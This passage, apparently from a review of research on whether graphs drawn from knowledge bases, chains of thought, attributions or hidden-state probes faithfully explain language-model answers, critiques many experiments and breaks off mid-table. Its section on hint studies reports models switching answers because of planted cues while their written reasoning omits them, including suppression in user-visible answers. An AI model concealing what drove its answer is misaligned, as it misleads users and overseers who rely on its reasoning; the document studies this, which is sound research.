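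They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning to choose replacement relations. The policy was rewarded for keeping the system's answers accurate, and it could choose only among the replacements that made the least sense. For instance, it changed the edge "print is an antonym of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwritten".

The table gives the accuracy of one system, MHGRN, which combined a graph network with the language model BERT. It answered commonsense and elementary science questions using ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday concepts.

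| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph, separate text-only model | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edges reattached | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph's vector set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

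On OpenBookQA, the system kept 4.4 of its 6 points of advantage over the text-only model even with the graph's vector set to zero. Most of the advantage therefore didn't come from information in the graph at test time. Training with a graph attached may have improved the rest of the system, or the two models may have trained differently.

The paper's summary of "little to no effect" omits a different result on CommonsenseQA. All four simple distortions eliminated the benefit of the graph there, so the system did depend on the graph's contents. The learned policy preserved a little over half of the benefit with relations that make no sense to people. The system could therefore get useful signals from edges whose labels no longer meant what a reader would take them to mean. The researchers rewarded the policy for accuracy, so this result may not hold for arbitrary nonsensical relations. An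 explanation that displayed the policy's edges might mislead readers even if those edges did influence the answer.

The researchers also found that the performance of systems that recommend films depended more on the graph's connections than on their labels. On the MovieLens dataset, swapping relations left the performance of both systems they tested unchanged to two decimal places. Deleting the edges made both perform worse than a system with no graph.

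Raman and colleagues also showed people the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily, using 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset. Three raters judged whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original CommonsenseQA paths scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance, while the distorted paths scored 0.35 and 0.12. On OpenBookQA, the distortion lowered the score for making sense from 0.36 to 0.20 but barely changed the relevance score. The raters agreed with one another only slightly, and ratings like these measure plausibility. Still, the low scores for even the undistorted paths are a problem for using such paths as explanations.

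### Reasoning or counting?

If the labels matter so little, the graph network may be doing something simpler than following a path. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, examined three systems of this type by removing parts of each network during training when this didn't reduce accuracy. They could remove the vectors that represent each node's concept, but the part that encodes edge and node types was much harder to remove.

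They then built a far simpler replacement. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 according to the type of relation and the types of node it connects. Each node adds up the numbers on its edges, each edge then adds the total of a neighbouring node to its own number, and the nodes add up again. The final total at one central node is the graph score, and

score of an option = text score + graph score.

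This counter had about 3,000 trainable numbers in its graph module, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN, the best of the earlier systems. With the language model RoBERTa supplying the text score, the counter scored 74.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.4 for QA-GNN and 68.7 for the text alone. Even when a small network computed the graph score from a handmade tally of how often each edge type occurred, the result was 74.1 per cent.

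The accuracies alone don't prove that QA-GNN was counting, because two systems can reach similar scores by different means. The pruning is better evidence, because it was done on the elaborate networks themselves. If a network doesn't need information about which concepts its nodes represent, a path from "print" to "handwritten" misrepresents what the network used, which may have been only the presence of a certain type of edge. The counter's graph score doesn't have this problem, because anyone can retrace the addition. But most of the counter's accuracy comes from the text score, which is as opaque as the base score that an ArgLLM gives a claim.

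### Taking the answer path away from current models

Chatbots can read the words in a triple, so these results don't directly apply to them. Canedo tested six recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each prompt contained 50 triples. Some formed the answer path, meaning the triples a correct database query would use, and the rest were other facts about nearby entities. In the strict version of the prompt, the model was told to use only the provided facts, and in the permissive version it could also use its own knowledge. Canedo then replaced the 50 triples with those from a different question.

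The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and superfluous parts of an answer.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Triples for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Triples for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (different wording) |

The answers that stayed correct after the substitution came from memory. Under the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 with the wrong triples on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. In a separate experiment with four of the models, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with irrelevant ones, which changed the score by only 0.003. The models were evidently good at ignoring irrelevant facts when they also had the useful ones.

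Many of the answers behind the strict column must have come from the graph. On the 82 simpler questions, the models scored 0.710 with the graph and 0.231 without it, and they can't have recalled what they didn't know. But the strict column doesn't show that all the answers came from the graph. Asked for the capital of France, a model could recall "Paris", look for a triple that agrees, and decline to answer if it finds none. Such a model would also do well with the right triples and fail with the wrong ones. Canedo notes that the substituted triples were not chosen to contradict the correct answer, so they can't rule this out as a triple naming a false capital would.

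The wording of the instruction can also distort comparisons. In an earlier version of the experiment, Canedo gave the strict prompt to models with a graph and a more relaxed one to models without. The graph then seemed to lower scores on the harder questions, by 0.338 on those needing four facts. When both groups got the strict prompt, the harm disappeared, and Canedo retracted the finding. The permissive column of the "None" row still has a similar mismatch, so the difference between 0.299 and 0.231 is only a rough estimate of how much wrong triples suppress a model's memory. The effect also varied between models. GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong triples than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with them.

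### When the graph contradicts what the model knows

Experiments with contradictory facts give mixed results, and most of them use ordinary text. Canedo cites Wu and colleagues, who found that language models used retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60 per cent of the time, and Xie and colleagues, who found that models stuck to memory more than 80 per cent of the time for popular entities. Because France is so well known, a test that gives it a false capital may make a model look more dependent on memory than it would be for an obscure town. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) notes that larger models often default to memory, though this depends on how coherent and reliable the source seems.

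Canedo reports that Zhao and colleagues lowered the F1 score of Reasoning on Graphs from 70 to 38 per cent with false triples. The graph clearly influenced many of those answers. The remaining score could come partly from answers the model had memorised and partly from questions that the false triples didn't affect.

Current models also seem to use the direction of an edge. *NoisyCausal* (2026) tested a language model on causal graphs with one to four errors and found that reversing edges damaged its reasoning more than deleting or adding them. A system that only counted edges would do worse after a deletion than after a reversal, unless it counted the two directions separately.

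### Which part of a path matters?

An answer can depend on the graph without depending on the whole path shown. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30 per cent of the edges from the graphs for 1,050 questions, varying only which edges they removed, and gave the same reduced graphs to thirteen systems. The table shows how many F1 points four of the systems lost. A negative number means the score improved.

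| System | F1 with full graph | Random edges | Edges near the question's entities | Edges near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, given the triples | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given the triples | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 15.8 |
| NSM, a trained graph network | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |

In all thirteen systems, removing edges near the answer hurt performance the most. Removing edges near the question's entities usually had little effect and sometimes helped. That is surprising if the systems follow edges one at a time from the question to the answer, because a missing first edge would block the path. The models given triples may instead have picked out an answer of the right kind from the names in the prompt. Removing all the edges around an answer takes its name out of the prompt, which would explain the larger drop.

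Another possible explanation is that the procedure removed mostly irrelevant facts. Many edges near the question's entities lie off the path to the answer, and the procedure never removed an edge that touched the answer itself. Removing only edges on the correct path would have made the first step easier to judge.

Some systems produce explanations by deleting parts of the graph. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes nodes, single edges or short sections of a path and records whether the output changes. Removing a section of a path had the most influence in 57 of 128 medical exam questions, compared with 41 for single nodes and 30 for single edges. This is as expected, since removing a section takes out more facts at once. The method is useful because it lists facts whose removal changes the answer. But it will leave out a fact that the model read in the graph but had also learned in training, since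 deleting that fact changes nothing.

### What a constrained path guarantees

Graph-constrained reasoning rules out invented paths. At each step, the model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t, and the program changes it to

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (total probability of the allowed tokens) if t continues a path in the graph, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each name is one token, and after "France → capital →" a model gives Paris a probability of 0.97 and Toulouse 0.001. If the graph contains only the false triple "France → capital → Toulouse", Toulouse is the only allowed continuation and its probability becomes 1. The graph alone determines what the model writes at that step, whatever probability the model gave Paris.

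But when the graph allows several options, the model's own probabilities determine which one it writes. After "France → contains city →", the graph might allow Paris, Toulouse and Lyon. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.97 and Lyon 0.002, the program raises Paris to 0.997. The model also chooses which relation to follow. A model that has memorized that Paris is the capital could avoid the false triple, write "France → largest city → Paris" and answer "Paris". Every edge on that path exists and the answer is correct, but the model would have chosen the path to suit the answer. A reader would wrongly conclude that it had inferred the capital from the size of the city.

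An experimenter could check for this by changing the graph again, so that France's largest city is also Toulouse. If the model then finds a third route to Paris, perhaps through the seat of government, it is probably starting from the answer. If it follows the capital relation for many countries and answers with whatever city it finds there, the question is more likely to be determining the route.

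Even when the path is constrained to the graph, a second model that writes the final answer without that constraint can receive "France → capital → Toulouse" and still output "Paris". A strict constraint can also block a true answer if the graph has no path to it. Similarly, *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes how a missing triple can end Think-on-Graph's search early.

Liu and colleagues make it harder for the model to steer toward an answer it learned in training. In their system, the model chooses a sequence of relations, such as "award winner" followed by "worked with", without naming the people along the way. A database query then finds everyone the sequence leads to, and a second sequence checks conditions such as nationality. With the false triple in place, choosing "capital" for France returns Toulouse regardless of what the model learned in training. The model could still pick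 a relation because of where it is likely to lead, but it has less information than a model that is shown "Paris" at the end of a path.

If their system can't find a usable sequence of relations, the language model answers from memory. They therefore score each answer by whether it came fully from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from the model. Users need this information with each answer too, because "Paris" looks the same whether it came from the graph or the model's memory.

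## Does a graph drawn from written reasoning show what the model did?

To draw a graph from a chain of thought, someone (usually another language model) has to read the text and decide what the nodes and edges are, whereas anyone can look up whether an edge exists in a knowledge graph. The resulting graph may not match the text. Even if it does, the text may not accurately describe what the original model computed.

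### From sentences to edges

Pirozelli and colleagues' system turns a written argument into a graph. It lists the claims in the text, leaves out any that play no part in the argument, and rewrites the rest so that each makes sense on its own. It then picks the main conclusion, asks a language model which other claims support or attack it, and repeats the question for each claim it finds until none are left. In one example, the text argues that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The finished graph has eight claims. The system added two of them itself, one of which is the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities.

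The text a reasoning model writes is longer and messier. The reasoning studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences, many of them plans or doubts rather than claims. The paper used GPT-4o to label each sentence by its function, such as recalling a fact, calculating or expressing uncertainty, and to list the earlier sentences it depends on. Other systems use categories from a particular field. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) converted 750 pieces of diagnostic reasoning into graphs with five types of node and seven types of edge. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues) labels the relation between a premise and a target using natural language inference, which judges whether one piece of text follows from another.

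All these edges are based on the meaning of the sentences. An edge means that a reader would take one sentence as a reason for another, or as something the other builds on. The instructions given to the labeling model can also create edges. Bogdan and colleagues told GPT-4o to mark a dependency only where a sentence clearly uses an earlier one, but also to make sure a path leads to the final answer. A model that follows the second instruction will draw a connected graph even when the text doesn't connect its earlier steps to its conclusion. Their main results don't rely on these edges, but a published diagram might.

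### How often does the graph misread the text?

The accuracy of this step is hard to sum up in one figure because researchers disagree about what a correct graph contains. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that the annotated collections of human-written arguments use different types of claim and relation, and that none marks unstated premises. They describe their own system's performance on these collections as "reasonable".

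Figures are firmer for the related task of spotting faults in a finished graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted one fault at a time, such as a duplicate label or a loop, into graphs that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught between 93 and 100 per cent of each type of fault in all three of its attempts. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6 per cent of the correct graphs when given them again. A simple program made none of these mistakes and took about a millisecond.

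The program can check only the form of a graph, though. It can confirm that a sentence appears in the source, but a language model or a person has to interpret the text to judge whether that sentence supports another. The graphs in this test also had only three to ten nodes. A text of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs of sentences that an edge could connect, so a low error rate on short texts is weak evidence of how many edges will be wrong in a long one.

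Asking the model which of its reasons support which may not be any safer. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with three Llama models and a small Ministral model, which had to explain why a piece of text was or wasn't toxic. The models gave plausible explanations at first, but gave inconsistent and irrelevant answers when asked how the individual reasons related to one another and to the verdict.

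### When the text leaves out the cause

A chain of thought can omit what determined the answer, and a graph drawn from that chain will omit it too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

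Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The models did so 10,276 times with the five types of hint added as text. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning disclosed the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

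| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |
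| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods can differ so much. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked for signs that the model relied on him. A text that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search and could fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. A graph of that text would have a node for the professor but no edge from it to the answer, even though his opinion had changed the answer.

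These rates depend on the experimental set-up as much as on the model. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double what Chen and colleagues found, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of disclosure and updates to the model may all have contributed. Rates in Young's study ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, readers are least likely to learn about a hint when it led the model to the right answer.

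What the graph shows also depends on which text it is drawn from. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young sees this as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked only for one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, many products show users only the answer or a summary, and a graph drawn from that will usually lack the hint.

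Such a graph can still look convincing. Suppose a model picks option C in a chemistry question because of the professor, but writes that the liquid boils at a low temperature, that its molecules therefore attract each other weakly, and that C must be right. The correct graph of this text runs from the boiling point to the weak attraction to C and omits the professor. The optional step that supplies unstated premises might add the rule linking boiling points to attraction, which would make the graph look complete.

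### Measuring influence instead of reading it

Bogdan and colleagues found a way to draw edges that doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the sentences. They go back to the point just before a sentence S and let the model continue from there 100 times, so that it usually writes something else in place of S. They also let it continue 100 times with S left in. Then they compare the final answers:

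importance of S = D(P(answer | a different sentence replaces S) ‖ P(answer | S is kept)).

D measures the distance between two distributions. Matton and colleagues used the same measure for changes to the input. The comparison excludes continuations in which the model only rephrased S, because they show little about what would have happened without S.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt influence the answer more than calculations or recalled facts do. Calculations are still necessary, but they score lower here because once an earlier sentence has set out what to calculate, the model will usually do the calculation however the next sentence is worded.

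The same procedure gives edges between sentences. The weight of an edge from S to a later sentence F is

P(F appears | S is kept) − P(F appears | a different sentence replaces S).

In one case, the model was working out how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It reached 187 − 98 = 89 and remarked that this seemed a large difference. The remark raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would announce a recheck of every step. The sentence in which it had added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later check of those 4s by 0.22. That total, 187, was one too low, and the model got the problem wrong. An argument graph has no suitable edge for this second influence, because adding up the 4s made the model less likely to check them again without being an argument against checking.

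### A missing bit

The main worked example in *Thought Anchors* is a question about how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first settled on 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The model's chances of answering correctly fell steadily until sentence 13, where it began converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. It calculated 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 binary digits, flagged the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and explained that leading zeros don't count.

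A graph based on meaning would credit the answer mostly to the calculation. Sentence 13 is not a reason to believe that the answer is 19, so a system like Pirozelli and colleagues' might well discard it as irrelevant. Yet resampling identified it as the turning point. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 also fails to show its importance, because the model has not yet done the calculation.

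Bogdan and colleagues looked inside the model in two further ways. The first uses attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads, called "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which tend to be plans, doubts and checks. These sentences divide the text into sensible stages. When the researchers disabled 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, accuracy on a separate set of problems fell from 64 to 28 per cent. Disabling 512 other heads reduced it to 37 per cent. The receiver heads seem to matter more, but the difference is clear only when over a quarter of all heads are disabled. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same attention measure to a smaller model and also found that many of the highest-scoring sentences were plans or reflections.

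Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not whether that information changed anything, so the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 case, this linked the sentence that states the conflict with the decision to recheck the answer of 20, and linked both to the later resolution. A careful reader would probably have drawn the same edges from the text.

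The methods agree only loosely. Across 20 pieces of reasoning, the edges found by blocking attention had an average correlation of 0.20 with those found by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures a sentence's total effect, while blocking attention is meant to isolate its direct effect. Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. But with correlations this low, any single edge in a graph could easily be an artefact of the method.

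The ten problems were also unusual, because Bogdan and colleagues chose ones that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. On a question that the model always answers correctly, replacing almost any sentence would leave the answer unchanged, so resampling would find little influence anywhere. The model might still be using its reasoning but reach the same answer another way when a sentence is replaced. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't yet deal well with such cases.

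Resampling doesn't recover an omitted cause either. If the model picks C because of the professor's opinion but never mentions it, that opinion is still in the prompt for all 200 continuations. The graph would show which sentences led to which, but not the professor's influence.

### Adding the prompt to the graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include the prompt. The nodes in their method, called CAGE, are the tokens of the prompt and of the generated text, although in practice they group tokens into sentences. (They call the result an attribution graph, but it doesn't contain internal features like those in the Dallas example.) For each generated sentence, an existing attribution method estimates the influence of everything before it. CAGE sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the edges leading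 into each sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results. If A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the table of total influences is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹.

Suppose the prompt contains a question and the professor's opinion, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning and then its answer. The reasoning gets 0.4 of its influence from the question and 0.6 from the opinion. The answer gets 0.8 from the reasoning, 0.15 from the question and 0.05 from the opinion. The opinion's total influence on the answer is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.53. Methods that count only direct influence from the prompt would give the opinion 0.05 out of 0.20, or a quarter. CAGE can therefore, in principle, show the influence of a hint that the reasoning never mentions.

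The scaling removes from the graph any sentence that makes the answer less likely, so the graph can't contain anything like an attack edge. It also makes the weights always add up to 1, so they don't show whether the earlier text as a whole had a large effect or hardly any. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a "structured abstraction" and don't claim that it directly interprets the model's internal computation.

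The first test of CAGE used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. A graph scored well if it spread influence fairly evenly over the relevant sentences. CAGE scored 40 per cent higher on average than methods that count only direct influence, though its best score was only 0.635 out of 1. The score measures faithfulness only if the model gave similar weight to every relevant sentence. If the model overlooked one, a faithful graph would show that and score lower.

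The second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers replaced sentences in the prompt with end-of-text markers, one after another, starting with those the graph rated most influential. If the ratings are right, the probability of the original output should fall quickly. With four small Llama and Qwen models, CAGE did better than the direct methods in all 80 comparisons in the main paper. The average improvement was 11 per cent on two of the datasets and 16 per cent on the third.

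That is good evidence that CAGE ranks prompt sentences better, but only indirect evidence about the edges between generated sentences, which are the new part of the graph. In the example, the professor influences the answer mainly through the reasoning. Another graph could give him a direct influence of 0.53 on the answer and no influence on the reasoning. Both graphs would rank the prompt sentences in the same order, so they would get the same result in the deletion test. To tell the graphs apart, someone would have to edit the reasoning sentence and see whether the answer changed.

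### Do similar graphs mean faithful reasoning?

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and compare the graphs. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) had three models write 20 chains of thought for each question. Each chain had three to six steps, and the model itself noted which earlier steps each step depended on. GPT-4o then split the steps into simple facts, which became the graph's nodes.

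To compare two graphs, a program works out an edit distance g, the cost of turning one graph into the other relative to their average size. Swapping one node for another costs little if their meanings are close. The similarity of the two graphs is

S = 0.4 × (similarity of their conclusions) + 0.6 × exp(−5g²),

and the coherence score for the question is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + average of (1 − S) over all pairs of graphs).

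If all 20 graphs are identical, the score is 1. If they all reach the same conclusion but differ by g = 0.5, S is about 0.57 and the score is 0.70.

Revalor and colleagues report that this score correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. They present the score as a measure of uncertainty, which should rise as faithfulness falls. But by their formula the score rises when the graphs agree, so the result means that the graphs tended to agree more when the reasoning was less faithful. Their discussion is inconsistent. They blame the problem on models that keep repeating the same flawed shortcut, but they also write that such repetition increases the distance between graphs, when it should reduce it.

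The result depends heavily on how they measure faithfulness. They give the model the first fact from a chain, then the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time. The formula in their appendix is

faithfulness = 1 − (share of these attempts that give the correct answer).

If a chain has five facts and the model answers correctly from the third fact onwards, the chain's faithfulness score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The rationale is that a model doesn't need the rest of its reasoning if it can answer early. But on an easy question, a model will answer correctly from the start and will also tend to write similar chains. That alone would produce a negative correlation between graph similarity and faithfulness score, even if similarity had nothing to do with whether the model used its reasoning. The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a chain from which the model never gets the right answer.

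The same formula affects another of the paper's findings. In that experiment, the models saw the most typical chain for a question and were told not to use its reasoning. In the two smaller models, accuracy gains tended to come with lower faithfulness scores, which the paper interprets as lucky guessing. But more correct answers automatically lower the faithfulness score, so some of this pattern would appear even if the models were not guessing.

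The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether the graphs help predict whether an answer is correct. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2025) reports that a graph-based confidence estimate consistently beat simpler methods on two models. But *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that estimators designed to capture the structure of the reasoning did not consistently beat simpler ones.

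Revalor and colleagues also use the graphs to choose an answer, taking it from the most typical of the 20 chains instead of by majority vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on school arithmetic and 9 points on medical questions. They argue that the lost answers were often unfaithful. When only the typical chain gave the right answer, the reasoning was judged faithful 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent when only majority voting was right. But "faithful" here means that a human annotator and Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning logically sound. The judges read only the text, so a model that chose its answer because of the professor and then wrote a sound argument for it would count as faithful.

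## Do hidden states contain the graph of a proof?

A model's text may not show what produced its answer, so some researchers use probes to look for the structure of the reasoning in the hidden states. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a property from the hidden states without changing the model. At the bank, a researcher could record the model's hidden states for thousands of applications, label each application "payslip" or "no payslip", and fit a weighted sum of the hidden-state values that separates the two groups. If the same weighted sum also separates new applications, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

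The bank's model may still hold this information without using it. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, acknowledge this problem, which earlier studies of probing had raised. They also wanted a simple probe, because a complex probe might learn to solve the task instead of reading the model's solution.

### One proof and three predictions

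In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for whole proofs in hidden states. Their main source was ProofWriter, a set of puzzles that each come with facts, rules and a proof. In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether Fiona is nice, given fourteen facts about four people, including that Fiona is cold. The proof uses five rules to show that she is nice.

The researchers turn the proof into a directed acyclic graph by making each statement a node and drawing an edge from each premise of a rule to its conclusion.

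| Statement | Edges from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | none (a fact in the puzzle) | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 5 |

The first probe has to predict a statement's depth, which depends on the longest path from that statement to the final conclusion. "Green" has an edge straight to "nice", but its longest path there goes through "young", "smart" and "red" and takes four steps. The longest path in the whole graph has five steps, so the depth of "green" is 5 − 4 = 1.

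The second probe predicts the distance between two statements, again along the longest path, and the third predicts adjacency, or whether an edge connects them. "Green" and "nice" are 4 steps apart and share an edge, while "young" and "red" are 2 steps apart and do not. Statements on separate branches of a proof have no distance, and the researchers leave those pairs out when they train and test the distance probe.

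To get the hidden states, they give the model the facts and rules followed by a single statement from the proof, such as "Fiona is smart". They average the hidden states of that statement's tokens at one layer to get a vector z. The predictions for statements u and v are then

depth score of u = w₁ · z_u

distance = w₂ · |z_u − z_v|

probability of an edge = sigmoid(w₃ · |z_u − z_v|)

Each w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The depth scores only have to put the statements in the right order.

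### What the probes recovered

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three probes did badly in the earliest layers, did best around layer 25, and got slightly worse after that. Zhong and colleagues compared them with three baselines. The probes kept a weak signal when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules, did even worse when simple features of the words replaced the hidden states, and recovered almost nothing when the correct labels were shuffled. The probes were therefore not relying on the wording of single statements, and they were too simple to fit arbitrary labels.

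A program then rebuilt the graph from the predictions. It took the statement with the highest depth score as the final conclusion and pointed every edge from the shallower statement to the deeper one. It gave each of the other statements its most probable outgoing edge and added any further edge that passed set thresholds for distance and probability. In one example, the graph from layer 22 had five of the six correct edges and few wrong ones. By layer 28, the longest correct edge had disappeared. Across the test set, the program was better at finding correct edges than at avoiding wrong ones.

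The same rise and decline appeared in other Qwen3 models, in four models from other families, and on school arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain information about where a statement belongs in a proof. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, and the evidence for it has several gaps. The following objections, which do not come from the paper, are an attempt to identify them.

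### A graph or just an order?

The program receives the right statements and only has to connect them. For Fiona, it gets the six in the table, so it never has to reject "Fiona is kind", which is true but irrelevant. Hou and colleagues had tested picking out the useful statements and arranging them as separate tasks, using the attention weights of an older model, LLaMA 7B, on ProofWriter proofs with a single inference step. They set the score for a network with random weights at 0 and for perfect recovery at 100. With four statements in the puzzle, LLaMA's attention weights scored 45 for picking out the useful statements and 93 for arranging them. With 24 statements, the scores were 9 and 80. LLaMA still answered 86 per cent of the 24-statement puzzles correctly, so it presumably found the useful statements in a way that the averaged attention weights barely showed.

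The three predictions also overlap. According to counts in the paper's appendix, 90 per cent of the pairs one level apart in depth have an edge, compared with 10 per cent of the pairs two to five levels apart. These counts imply that someone who knew only the correct depths could draw an edge between every pair one level apart and get an F1 score of 0.86, because 90 per cent of the edges drawn would be right and they would include 82 per cent of the true edges. In Fiona's proof, this method would produce a chain from "cold" to "nice" and miss the only two edges outside that chain, from "green" to "smart" and from "green" to "nice".

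A good reconstruction could therefore come mostly from knowing the order of the statements. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "not purely sequential", and the long edges matter most for that conclusion. The paper shows that edges spanning more levels become readable in later layers. But the scores were rescaled separately for each span, so they show which layers recover each span best, but not how well those layers recover it.

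### Whose proof is it?

The target graph comes from the dataset, but a model can reach the right answer by another route. Some ProofWriter questions have more than one annotated proof, and Hou and colleagues excluded them from their study. The problem is more obvious in the programming tasks that Zhong and colleagues also used, where they derived the graph from a reference solution in Python while the model wrote its own program. Even when there is only one proof, the graph doesn't show how the model found it. A model could start from "cold" and apply rules until it reached "nice", or start from "nice" and look for rules that would establish it.

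In the main experiment, the model saw the puzzle and a single statement in each run, without having to answer the question, and the researchers assembled the graph from these separate runs. When "Fiona is smart" appears after a list of facts and rules, the model may well work out how that statement follows from them, but it might never do so when it has to answer whether Fiona is nice. The experiment shows that the model can place a statement within a proof, but not that it builds the proof to reach its answer.

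A puzzle with two proofs of different shapes would make a better test. Researchers could see which proof's graph the probes recover, then delete a fact that only one of the proofs needs. If the probes recover the first proof's graph, but deleting a fact that only the second needs changes the answer, the recovered graph does not show how the model reached its answer.

### While the model is writing

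Zhong and colleagues also applied the probes while models wrote out their reasoning. In one version, they stopped the model after a set number of tokens and appended each statement from the proof. In the other, they read the hidden states where the model itself had mentioned those statements. At first, the recovered graphs were about equally accurate whether or not Qwen3-14B went on to answer correctly. As the model wrote, the graphs became more accurate in the runs that ended in a correct answer and stayed about the same in the others.

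This may help flag wrong answers, but the text itself could explain it. A model that answers correctly has usually written out much of the proof, with "green" before "young" and "young" before "smart", and its later hidden states can encode that order from the text. To test whether the probes detect anything more, researchers would need to compare them with a predictor given only the order in which the model mentioned the statements.

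### Steering towards the correct graph

The steering experiment was meant to show that the structure affects the answer. The researchers let Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens and found the places where it had mentioned statements from the correct proof. They then changed the layer 21 hidden states at those places, by at most 0.1 per cent of their size, to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The model continued writing, and in some runs the researchers intervened again at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

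They used 121 questions that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, and ran each three times. The table shows how many of the 363 continuations in each group were correct.

| Interventions | Originally wrong | Originally right |
|---|---|---|
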